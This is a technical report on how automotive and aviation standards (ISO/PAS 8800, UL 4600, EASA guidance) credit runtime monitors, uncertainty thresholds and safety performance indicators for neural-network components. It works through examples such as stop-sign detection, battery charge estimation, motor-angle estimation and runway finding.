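Clause 10 comes closest to a rule on monitors. In Hawkins's account, the developer must define sufficient measures to ensure that the AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from errors that contribute to harm. These measures can be architectural, which would include a monitor, or part of the development process, such as better training. The developer must also argue that the chosen combination is effective.

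The requirement refers to the combination, so a developer can comply without working out how much the monitor contributes on its own. This is enough to count the monitor as supporting evidence. To claim a specific reduction in residual risk, the developer would also have to compare the hazardous error rate with and without the monitor.

Clause 10.5 and Annex G contain examples of measures. In the August 2024 draft, Annex G has headings for architectural redundancy, mitigation of out-of-distribution data, "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models", and monitoring of the environment. The heading on calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy) is under "Training safety measures", next to the tuning of training settings and separate from environment monitoring. The annex is informative in both the draft and the published edition, so a developer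 can comply without using any of these techniques.

The evidence for a monitor would come mainly from verification and validation, in Clause 12. Hawkins lists requirements to test components that can run on their own, to test the integrated AI system, and to confirm that the system meets its allocated safety requirements once it is in the vehicle. For a learned monitor, these would mean a test on recorded images, a test with the network it monitors, and a test in the car, where the alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to act. Each test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria.

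The results then go into the assurance argument that Clause 8 describes. The clause's headings include categories of evidence and the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Annex B (informative) contains an example argument for supervised learning. In the draft, the annex also shows how to use "assurance claim points" to attach separate justifications to an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A developer who claims that a monitor flags nine misses in ten could use a claim point to justify the assumption that the test images represent winter streets.

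None of the requirements in Hawkins's list has a number for the risk reduction a monitor earns.

### Measures during operation

Clause 14 covers the period after release. Much of the monitoring described there is the manufacturer's surveillance of the fleet rather than runtime monitoring in the car. A runtime monitor may have a fraction of a second to prevent one accident, while fleet surveillance may take weeks to reveal that the system has problems with a whole class of pedestrians. ISO's scope statement counts monitoring from outside the vehicle as an indirect influence on safety.

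According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the manufacturer to define processes for continued assurance, to have a way to respond when a risk becomes unacceptable, and to get any modified AI system approved again before it returns to operation. Its contents list has headings for technical safety measures, field data collection and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. A runtime monitor could serve as a technical safety measure, and its alarms could feed the field data.

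If field data show that a monitor flags only 70% of dangerous misses instead of the 90% its developer claimed, three times as many go unflagged as the developer claimed. The re-evaluation should then reduce the monitor's credit or lead to a change in the system, which needs new approval.

### From missed stop signs to a limit on haze

In Hawkins's use case, a self-driving vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to recognise British traffic signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins does not give the number. The developer divides this limit by the number of stop signs the vehicle is likely to pass in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

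The network processes many successive video frames of each sign, and a separate decision component combines the results. Hawkins considers the frame rate, the vehicle's speed and its braking distance, and requires the network to correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path. Two other requirements limit false detections and require the network to locate each sign to within 1.2 metres.

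A network that succeeds in 95% of frames can still miss too many stop signs if its errors are concentrated on a few of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the vehicle passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss only one. At 50 km/h it covers the last 80 metres before a sign in 5.8 seconds, which gives about 58 frames at ten frames per second. If the network misses about three scattered frames per sign, the decision component can easily find the sign. But suppose the network detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the remaining one, perhaps because it is covered in graffiti. The network still succeeds in 95% of frames, but the vehicle misses ten signs in 1,000 miles, which is ten times the limit.

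A monitor's detection rate has the same weakness if the developer measures it frame by frame. A monitor that flags most of the scattered misses would have a high detection rate but prevent almost no accidents. For this function, the developer needs to know how many of the completely missed signs the monitor flags in time.

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one figure that developers can use in training: the network must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score, which has a maximum of 1, reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The developer must justify that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements and show that the network maintains this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the signs. Because mAP is an average over a test set, the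 vehicle cannot use it to determine whether the network's output for the current frame is reliable.

In the verification step, the developer adds more and more artificial haze to images, to represent fog, until the network no longer meets the requirement. The chosen network keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins mentions that such findings may lead the developer to renegotiate the requirements, for example to let the vehicle operate only up to a certain level of fog.

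The use case includes one runtime measure. The software that prepares images for the network might reject an image if the light is too low, the noise is too high or the camera is visibly damaged, and the vehicle could then enter a safe state. Hawkins offers no evidence for this measure, such as a rejection threshold, the share of bad images detected, the rate of false rejections or a test of the safe state. The use case also stops before the operation phase, and its evidence concerns how well the network performs on accepted images.

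The haze result could supply the missing threshold, though Hawkins does not use it this way. The vehicle would have to estimate the haze in each image, and the developer would have to relate the artificial haze to real fog. If the estimate could be 0.1 too low, the monitor would have to alarm at 0.4 to keep the network within its tested range. The developer would then need to show how often the monitor accepts images with denser haze, how often it rejects usable images, and whether the vehicle can stop safely when it no longer has images. Monitoring haze, however accurately, would not address the sign covered in graffiti.

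### A threshold for uncertainty

A worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm includes an uncertainty threshold. It concerns a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is outside the ODD, on a similar road close to a motorway, but wrongly locates itself on the motorway. It offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrong path and hits something.

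In Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis, the function receives no ASIL under ISO 26262, because the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable. The same hazard still needs a residual risk assessment under ISO 21448, because it could cause severe injury and is not trivial to control. They assume that the assessed risk is too high and start from the requirement that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the vehicle stays within the ODD.

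The monitor is derived from a safety analysis. At least five times a second, the system combines data from several kinds of sensor into a score for its confidence that it is inside the ODD. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way. With a new score every 200 milliseconds, up to 300 milliseconds may pass between a change in conditions and the request, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 11 metres.

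Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and do not derive the 0.80 threshold from data. Even if the score were well calibrated, a value of 0.80 would mean that the car is outside its ODD one time in five. The score could also stay high throughout the opening hazard, in which the car is wrong about its location, if the map, the satellite position and the camera all suggest a motorway. The threshold would help only when the sensors disagree or give weak evidence.

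Another requirement in the example shows how hard it can be to keep such figures consistent. The detector must classify its position correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If each of the five scores per second counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error in ten hours is therefore much stricter, and an assessor would have to ask which of the two requirements the developer has tested.

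The proposed route to credit is sound in outline. The developer measures classification errors and response times in many test scenarios, estimates the residual risk and compares it with the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements, for instance by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the criterion, at most one in 1,000 false classifications could lead to an undesired event. The example has no test data to show that the monitor, the driver and chance together keep the rate that low.

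### A battery estimator and a motor controller

Two applications from 2025 concern simpler components than a road camera. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a neural network that estimates a car battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. Overcharging can overheat it and, in extreme cases, lead to thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

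Skoglund and colleagues propose a monitor without AI that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. This is meant to let developers assign the strict safety requirements to the simple monitor and develop it by conventional methods. However, the network keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the network. Their monitor handles only some of the failure modes, so they list concerns that remain with the network, including outputs stuck at a plausible value and estimates with a constant offset.

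The experiments tested the network alone. The researchers took recorded voltage, current and temperature data, fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, and compared the resulting estimates with those from clean data. They repeated this for 62 bit positions in each input. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature faults. The effect also depended on the charge level. One stuck voltage bit changed the estimates only below about 44% charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

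These results support the case for a monitor but give no evidence that the proposed one works, and Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluating its effectiveness to future work. The network was most sensitive to voltage faults, and the monitor also relies on voltage. If both use the same sensor, a single fault can cause errors in both. The monitor was intended to justify moving safety requirements away from the network, but the published evidence supports at most part of that transfer.

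Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, went further and measured how monitors respond. Their white paper, from the chip maker Infineon and Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network that replaces a physical sensor by estimating the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They simulated how errors in the estimated angle affect motor speed and set a tolerance of 3 degrees. At least 95% of the network's estimates must stay within that tolerance under a stated range of disturbances.

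The study tested four out-of-distribution detectors on larger disturbances. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, accounting for how the input features vary together. Diagonal distance is a variant that needs less computation. Kernel density estimation calculates how densely the training data fill the region around an input, and the histogram method does something similar with counts for each feature. The table gives the approximate share of samples each detector flagged at the strongest disturbance.

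| Disturbance | Alarms wanted | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | many | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | many | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | many | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Change in gain | few | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Brief faults and dropouts | few | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

No detector did well in every test. The histogram method caught all the noisy samples and more offsets than any other detector, but it also flagged 83% of samples under a change in gain and up to almost 90% at low motor loads, two conditions in which few alarms were wanted. Several detectors flagged about 3% of undisturbed samples in some tests. If the network produced 1,000 estimates a second, that would be 30 false alarms a second, so the controller would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

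These percentages are shares of all samples in a disturbed recording, including any for which the network's estimate was still within 3 degrees, so they do not measure detection coverage. Scholz and colleagues also tuned the threshold separately for each detector and each type of disturbance. In a car, the type of disturbance is not known in advance, so a monitor with one fixed threshold would probably do worse.

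The brief faults in the table affected only about 1% of the test data, so even if every affected estimate had been wrong, the overall share within tolerance would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the network behaves during a dropout, or of whether a detector would flag one. Scholz and colleagues nonetheless consider it acceptable that the detectors ignore these faults, because they find that the network remains accurate under them.

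Scholz and colleagues assigned the detectors no numerical credit. They conclude that out-of-distribution detection alone may not be sufficient and recommend combining it with other checks, such as plausibility checks on the whole system. They also describe uncertainty quantification as a second kind of runtime monitoring but did not implement it. The motor controller's chip is suitable for ASIL D, but that rating does not cover the network's estimates or the detectors' alarms.

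Part of the work by Scholz and colleagues directly addresses a requirement of the specification. According to Hawkins, developers must identify differences between the development environment and the hardware the component will run on, and evaluate how those differences affect safety. Scholz and colleagues converted their network to the chip's lower-precision arithmetic and compared the outputs. More than 95% of the differences were within 0.005, against a limit of about 0.017, which corresponds to one degree. A detector needs a similar check because rounding can push its score across the alarm threshold.

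### The planned successor

ISO has begun to replace the 2024 specification. After dropping earlier proposals for a revision in parts, it registered two new projects on 7 October 2026, both for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and any use in a vehicle. The 2024 text distinguishes output insufficiencies from systematic and hardware errors. Both new scope statements refer only to "AI errors", so the term "output insufficiencies" may be dropped.

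A technical report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, has been in preparation since June 2026. It may help developers choose measures for a monitor, but technical reports do not set requirements. ISO intends later parts of the new standard to refine the general requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. A rule on uncertainty estimates or monitors would fit best in those parts.

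## What must a UL 4600 safety case show before it relies on a monitor?

Under UL 4600, a developer who relies on a monitor must show that the vehicle as a whole is acceptably safe with the monitor in place, and must keep checking this in service. The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and how well the monitor has to perform. Because the standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, the fallback cannot be a warning to an attentive driver, which is the fallback in several of ISO 21448's examples.

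UL sells the standard, and much of the public information about its clauses comes from engineers who work with it. Anyone can download Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), a draft mostly identical to the first edition. The draft is a less reliable guide to the current wording because the standard has since been revised twice. The 2022 edition changed the requirements on safety cases and risk assessment, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, and a third edition followed a year later.

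According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses. Under these clauses, prompts give more detailed points for the safety case to address, each graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Some prompts are instead labelled "pitfall" and describe known ways of going wrong. Developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

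UL 4600 also sets no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk, as Underwriters Laboratories (2020) explained when it published the first edition. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this to the standard's definitions. A vehicle is "safe" if its overall risk after mitigation is acceptable as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in that same safety case. The people who write the safety case therefore have a good deal of latitude.

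Under UL 4600, experts within the development team assess the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to the standard, describes these roles in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021.

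### Counting the risk of the whole vehicle

One highly recommended prompt, 6.1.1.3.a, is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. Koopman and Widen explain that in ordinary automotive practice, engineers tend to reduce the risk of each hazard separately and treat the vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

A monitor's fallback can reduce one risk and increase another. Koopman and Widen describe driverless taxis that stopped in the road when they met situations they could not handle. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of interference by such taxis, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody showed definitively that these incidents harmed anyone, but a stopped taxi can delay a fire engine stuck behind it. A developer who sums the risks has to weigh the pedestrians saved by the monitor against the harm caused by its stops,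 including harm to people far from the vehicle.

Koopman and Widen also argue that an autonomous vehicle must enforce its own operational limits because it has no driver to do so. It may have to refuse a journey if snow is forecast, and it needs an acceptably safe response if snow starts unexpectedly during one. A monitor that detects snow supports part of this argument, but the safety case also needs evidence that the vehicle's response is acceptably safe.

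### Perception, unfamiliar inputs and failed monitors

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that the voting draft of UL 4600 requires a claim of acceptable perception performance (clause 8.4.1) to be supported by at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate. For the pedestrian detector, these are the rate at which it misses people and the rate at which it reports people who are not there. The developer may add "other relevant metrics", which could include an uncertainty estimate, but that estimate could not replace the miss rate. The draft does not prescribe how to run the tests.

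For confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs, the most useful openly available source is Koopman's commentary, which describes suitable measurements without grading them. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020) includes counts of surprises, such as how often the system classifies an object with poor confidence or switches back and forth between two classifications. A rise in these counts may mean that the streets now contain objects missing from the training data. Confidence scores therefore help engineers notice that perception is performing poorly somewhere in the fleet, even if they do not reliably identify the frame in which the network misses a pedestrian.

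A broken monitor is as easy to overlook as the failing computer in Koopman's example of a redundant pair. If one computer crashes every ten minutes instead of once a year, as the safety analysis assumed, passengers may notice nothing all day because the other takes over. But both will fail together much sooner than the analysis predicts. The developer therefore has to look for monitor failures deliberately, for example by feeding the monitor a few known bad images before each journey.

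To assess independence, Koopman recommends checking whether one sensor's errors are correlated with certain types of object. If a camera mostly fails on people in dark clothing, the developer should check whether a monitor that uses the same camera also fails on them.

### An example argument

According to UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case should answer thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. Each answer should describe how the vehicle's systems respond and fall back, state the timing the developer assumes, and give the test, simulation or field evidence that supports the response. An argument that relies on a monitor needs all of this.

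Koopman (2021) gives a simple example of a claim, that the system avoids pedestrians. It rests on sub-claims that the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot. Suppose the developer of a driverless taxi adds a monitor to this argument and claims that it and the fallback together avert at least nine in ten dangerous misses by the network. With invented figures, the supporting part of the safety case might look like this:

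| Sub-claim | Evidence | An assessor's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The network dangerously misses a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 hours | Miss rate on recorded drives within the ODD | Do the recordings include winter clothing? Could the people who labelled them see everyone in the street? |
| The monitor flags 95% of those misses in time to stop | A replay of 400 recorded misses, with timely alarms for 380 | Did the developer choose the alarm threshold using the same 400 misses? |
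| The taxi stops safely after 99% of these alarms | Track tests and simulation | Did the tests include wet roads and close traffic? What if the taxi blocks a fire engine? |
| No single fault disables both network and monitor | An analysis of shared parts | Both use the same camera. What happens when its lens is dirty? |

If the figures are right, they support the claim. The monitor and fallback avert about 94% of dangerous misses (0.95 × 0.99), which leaves roughly one in 17,000 hours. The standard does not specify how many recorded misses are enough to support the 95% figure, which is a statistical question.

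Safety engineers call doubts like those in the last column "defeaters". In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, the developer must either answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). For a dirty lens, the developer might answer with a test in which a separate sensor detects the dirt and the taxi pulls over. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for this type of argument for Britain's defence research laboratory. The templates cover a safety monitor in a system with a learned component, as well as generic defeaters.

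### Safety performance indicators

Much of the evidence in the table predates the taxi's release. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which show whether a claim still holds in service. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains why each part is needed. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on the other sensors, so the 1% is not an SPI until the developer sets a limit and names the claim that depends on staying within it. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false and the safety case needs attention.

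Lagging SPIs count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading SPIs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, should reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues list the provisions that deal with SPIs, and several bear directly on a monitor:

| Provision | Status | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 16.1.1 | requirement | The safety case must include SPIs |
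| Prompt 5.4.3.2 | required | SPIs must support evidence about aspects that are difficult to reproduce, which could include rare misses |
| Prompt 6.5.1.3 | highly recommended | The developer estimates the risk after mitigation from leading measurements, then corrects the method against actual outcomes |
| Prompt 14.6.2.2 | required | When updating the software, the developer considers whether the SPIs need updating too |
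| Note 16.2.2.6.2 | note | Lagging SPIs alone are not acceptable |

Many SPI violations, unlike a runtime monitor's alarms, call for no action by the vehicle, and some are visible only in fleet-wide records. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. When such an incident occurs, engineers must check the fleet's history to tell whether it was the permitted one or part of a trend.

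To measure the monitor's missed detections, the developer first has to find out when the network missed a pedestrian. Koopman suggests using redundant sensors. If three kinds of sensor vote on whether a pedestrian is present, the vehicle can behave safely when one is wrong and record which one was outvoted. For the taxi, each confirmed case in which lidar and radar detected a pedestrian and the camera network did not would count as a network miss. The SPI would be the share of these misses for which the monitor raised a timely alarm, with a threshold of 95%.

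Suppose 500 taxis together drive 5,000 hours a day. At one miss in 1,000 hours, they would record about 150 misses in 30 days, and the monitor should flag all but seven or eight of them. If it fails to flag 30, its detection coverage is 80% and the sub-claim is false. A single taxi driving ten hours a day would record about one miss in 100 days, too few to judge the monitor.

The taxi records nothing if all three sensors miss the pedestrian, and the vote counts a correct detection as an error if only the camera detects the pedestrian. Near misses, complaints and collisions have to supply some of the missing information, which is one reason to keep lagging SPIs alongside leading ones.

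The fallback needs its own SPIs. Koopman recommends recording both how often a fallback activates and how often it works, and warns that the safety calculation changes dramatically if it works 90% of the time when the developer assumed 99%. In the taxi example, the share of dangerous misses averted would fall from 94% to 85.5%. More than twice as many would get through, and the claim that nine in ten are averted would be false even though the monitor performed as specified.

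*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that measuring whether a claim holds, as an SPI does, can also reveal an unknown edge case missing from the argument behind the claim. For example, the monitor's SPI might fall below 95% every December because of winter coats, which nobody had predicted would be a problem.

Ratiu and colleagues note that a violated SPI falsifies its claim, but a claim can be false even when its SPI is within its limit. A large safety case also has too many claims to give each one an SPI. They therefore propose "meta-SPIs" to check the set of SPIs. One checks for vehicle-level losses that no lower-level SPI signalled in advance. If a taxi hits a pedestrian while every indicator for the network, monitor and fallback is within its limit, the developer knows that the indicators were insufficient. This check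 works only after a loss, but a similar one that uses near misses could give earlier warning.

After a violation, the operator can reduce the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or ground the fleet, while engineers correct the safety case, the software or the training data. How quickly they must act depends on the added risk and the size of the fleet.

### Updating confidence during operation

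Ordinary SPIs give a yes-or-no answer. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to adjust the confidence in a claim gradually as SPI data arrive. Subjective logic represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. If r observations support the claim, s count against it, and N is the sum of r, s and a fixed weight W, then

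b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

W is usually 2, and its effect is to keep uncertainty high until there are enough observations.

The test used a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before operation, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty below 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added uncertainty by hand, because a large number of cones does not guarantee a good dataset.

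The detector ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the opinion was updated after every ten frames. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give a belief of 7/12 (0.58), a disbelief of 3/12 (0.25) and an uncertainty of 2/12 (0.17).

The update first pools the new observations with the old ones, using an operation called cumulative fusion. A second operation, the refuting challenger, then moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Without the extra uncertainty, pooling three bad frames with more than 2,000 detected cones would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. If the refuting challenger then moved a quarter of that belief, to match the disbelief of 0.25, belief would fall to about 0.72. Herd and colleagues designed the update so that violations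 have an immediate effect and confidence returns slowly.

In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, but ended lower than it started. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. After a short drive at night, considerable uncertainty remained because there were few observations.

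These results show that the numbers change as intended, but not that a drop in belief warns of danger early enough to help, because the experiment did not compare the drops with later accidents or near misses. The penalty also means the result cannot be used as an error rate. A belief of 0.72 would not mean that the detector finds 72% of cones, so a developer could not use that figure to calculate residual risk.

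The choice of SPI is also a problem. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though its recall would be far below the 95.66% in the original evidence. Frames without cones count as successes, so driving along an empty road would raise confidence in the detector. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, an assumption that Herd and colleagues hope to relax. At ten frames a second, ten minutes of driving past the same roadworks would add 6,000 observations, more than twice the number of cones in the original test.

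The simulator also has a record of where every cone is, which a real vehicle lacks. A developer could apply the method to the pedestrian monitor by using each miss confirmed by other sensors as an observation. A timely alarm would count as a success and a missing alarm as a failure, and driving on empty roads would add no observations.

### Weak arguments

Critics might object that a standard without thresholds can accept weak arguments. The developer of the taxi could define acceptable risk loosely, test the monitor on easy cases and have a colleague audit the paperwork. Some published work supports this worry. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes write a safety argument to document decisions they have already made. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) supplements an earlier qualitative evaluation of a driverless freight train under UL 4600,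 on the grounds that real certification also needs a probabilistic risk analysis. Koopman himself warns that a claim of conformance may rest on the opinion of an internal team that reports to the engineering manager and is under pressure to say yes.

UL 4600 makes weak arguments visible to an assessor. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the assessment checks that the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A developer who relies on a monitor must write down the claim and the evidence for it, so an assessor can ask, for example, why all 400 recorded misses date from one summer. A fixed threshold would not necessarily lead an assessor to ask this, and if the standard required 90% coverage, a developer could reach it by choosing misses that the monitor detects easily.

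The reply is convincing about gaps in an argument but less so about poor evidence. An auditor checking completeness will notice that nothing supports the claim about the fallback, but may not know enough about neural networks to question the 400 misses. The developer's own team is largely responsible for the technical judgement, and the assessment report need not reveal the safety case's contents to anyone outside the company.

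SPIs make up for some of this, because field data can contradict a claim that the assessor accepted. But the developer also sets the SPI thresholds, and might claim 95% coverage while setting the threshold at 80%. The monitor could then overlook four times as many misses as the safety case assumes without violating the SPI. An assessor can catch this by comparing the two numbers, which requires no expertise in machine learning.

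## What does the European aviation regulator accept, and what does it refuse?

Unlike UL 4600, which leaves developers to decide how much a monitor counts, EASA sets some limits in advance. It expects learned components to have monitors, and it lets a monitor with a conventional backup make up for some missing evidence about how a network learned and why it gives its answers. But a monitor cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment. For now, EASA also refuses learned components at the highest assurance levels and does not allow the assurance level to be reduced for items inside a learned component.

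These positions come from EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024, written for applicants, the companies that seek approval for products such as aircraft or air traffic equipment. The paper contains objectives, worded "The applicant should", and "anticipated means of compliance" (MOCs), which describe ways to meet them. None of this is binding, and following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA may refer to the material in an individual project, for example in a certification review item, a formal record of an issue that the applicant must resolve.

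Issue 02 covers the first two of EASA's three levels of AI. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who makes the decision. At Level 2, it can also act, but the person can override it. The fallback after an alarm is therefore often a pilot or an air traffic controller.

Suppose a small passenger aircraft has a camera and a neural network that finds the runway and shows the pilot where to steer. The figures for this aircraft are invented.

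### Inputs outside the domain

EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the "AI/ML constituent". A constituent contains at least one item with a learned model, together with the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. MOC-SA-01-3 deals with inputs that fall outside either domain. EASA expects applicants to need one or more of the following:

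- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the ODD or the operational domain;
- functions that let the constituent keep delivering the intended behaviour outside its ODD;
- functions that keep the system safe outside its operational domain.

The runway finder's ODD might exclude snow because the training images contained none, while the aircraft's operational domain includes it. When the monitor detects snow, the constituent could switch to a runway position calculated from satellite navigation and an airport database. Night landings might be outside both domains, in which case the system cannot perform its function and EASA expects an alert and a procedure, such as ignoring the display and flying on the ordinary instruments.

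Detection is harder for some inputs than for others. A computer can easily compare altitude or distance with fixed limits, but an image has perhaps a million pixels, and no simple limit on their values separates a familiar runway from an unfamiliar one. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator for such inputs. This technique is related to the monitoring methods in *CoDANN II*, EASA's joint study with the avionics company Daedalean. If the discriminator is a learned model, the objectives for learned models apply to it too. MOC-SA-01-3 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

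*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, objects that EASA makes the two domains central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on defining them, and proposes a framework for doing so. The objection matters because a monitor can check only the limits that developers define. If the developer of the runway finder forgets to include wet tarmac in the ODD parameters, a monitor that checks those parameters will accept wet runways, however badly the network performs on them.

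MOC-SA-01-3 is also based on the assumption that the network performs as expected inside its ODD. The parts of the guidance on uncertainty and failure probabilities cover errors on permitted inputs.

### Uncertainty before and during flight

Under MOC-SA-01-4, the applicant lists the sources of uncertainty that affect the constituent and classifies each as epistemic or aleatory. For the runway finder, sensor noise and inaccurate labels would be aleatory, while a shortage of images of sloping runways would be epistemic.

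MOC-SA-01-5 treats aleatory and epistemic uncertainty differently. Applicants should minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, assess its effects on the whole system, and allow for it in any calculation without compromising safety. EASA presents this as a continuation of existing practice, because engineers do not know the failure rates of conventional components precisely either, and the guidance for large aircraft already requires them to allow for that.

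EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance. The applicant carries out planned activities to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs as required on new data and in adverse conditions. The objectives include collecting data that match the ODD, keeping training and test data separate, confirming that the ODD and datasets are appropriate, and testing the model's robustness.

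The prescribed remedy for the missing runways is therefore to collect images of sloping runways and train on them. A runtime uncertainty estimate that rises whenever the network sees a slope would alert the pilot to the gap in the training data but would not fill it. EASA writes that AI applications "may be able to estimate uncertainties" in their outputs, and that these estimates "may then feed monitoring functions", which contribute to the safety case or supply data for the safety assessment in service. This wording permits such a monitor but gives it no particular weight.

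Learning assurance covers some monitoring as well as the quality of training data. Under Objective DA-02, applicants must capture requirements for monitoring the ODD and the constituent's performance, and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A later objective requires them to verify that these requirements are met.

This scheme is weakest when the training data has gaps that nobody has noticed. An applicant can list sloping runways as a source of epistemic uncertainty only after noticing that the training set lacks them. If every review of the data misses a gap, a novelty detector may be the only protection during the flight. EASA makes some allowance for such unknowns, but in a separate part of the guidance that covers safety risk mitigation.

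### From test results to failure probabilities

Aviation engineers do not normally calculate a failure probability for software. In safety assessments, they treat only hardware failures as random and rely on a disciplined development process to make software errors unlikely enough. But for learned components, EASA wants a probability whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative. The benchmark resembles the GAMAB principle in ISO 21448, which says the risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system.

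The applicant first establishes how the constituent can fail and how each failure could be detected (MOC-SA-01-6). The runway finder, for example, might show no runway, show one in the wrong place, or show a motorway as a runway. The applicant then chooses performance metrics that give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability (MOC-SA-01-7).

MOC-SA-01-8 adds a margin because a network usually does worse on new data than on the data it learned from. The in-sample error, E_in, is the average error on the training data. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the average error to expect in operation, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap. If g is an upper bound on that gap, then

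E_out ≤ E_in + g

Suppose the network puts the runway dangerously far from its true position in 0.2% of the training images, and the applicant can show that the rate on new images is at most 0.3 percentage points higher. The safety assessment should then use an error rate of 0.5%. EASA expected the research project MLEAP to refine this method. If the bound is so loose that the margin becomes unworkable, the applicant can constrain the training to tighten the bound, or change the system's architecture.

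EASA cautions that these errors are averages. An average of 0.5% could consist of 0.1% in clear air and 8.1% in haze, if one image in twenty is hazy:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8.1% = 0.5%

For a pilot landing in haze, the relevant figure is 8.1%. The applicant must also convert errors per image into hazardous events per landing, and a single approach produces hundreds of similar images.

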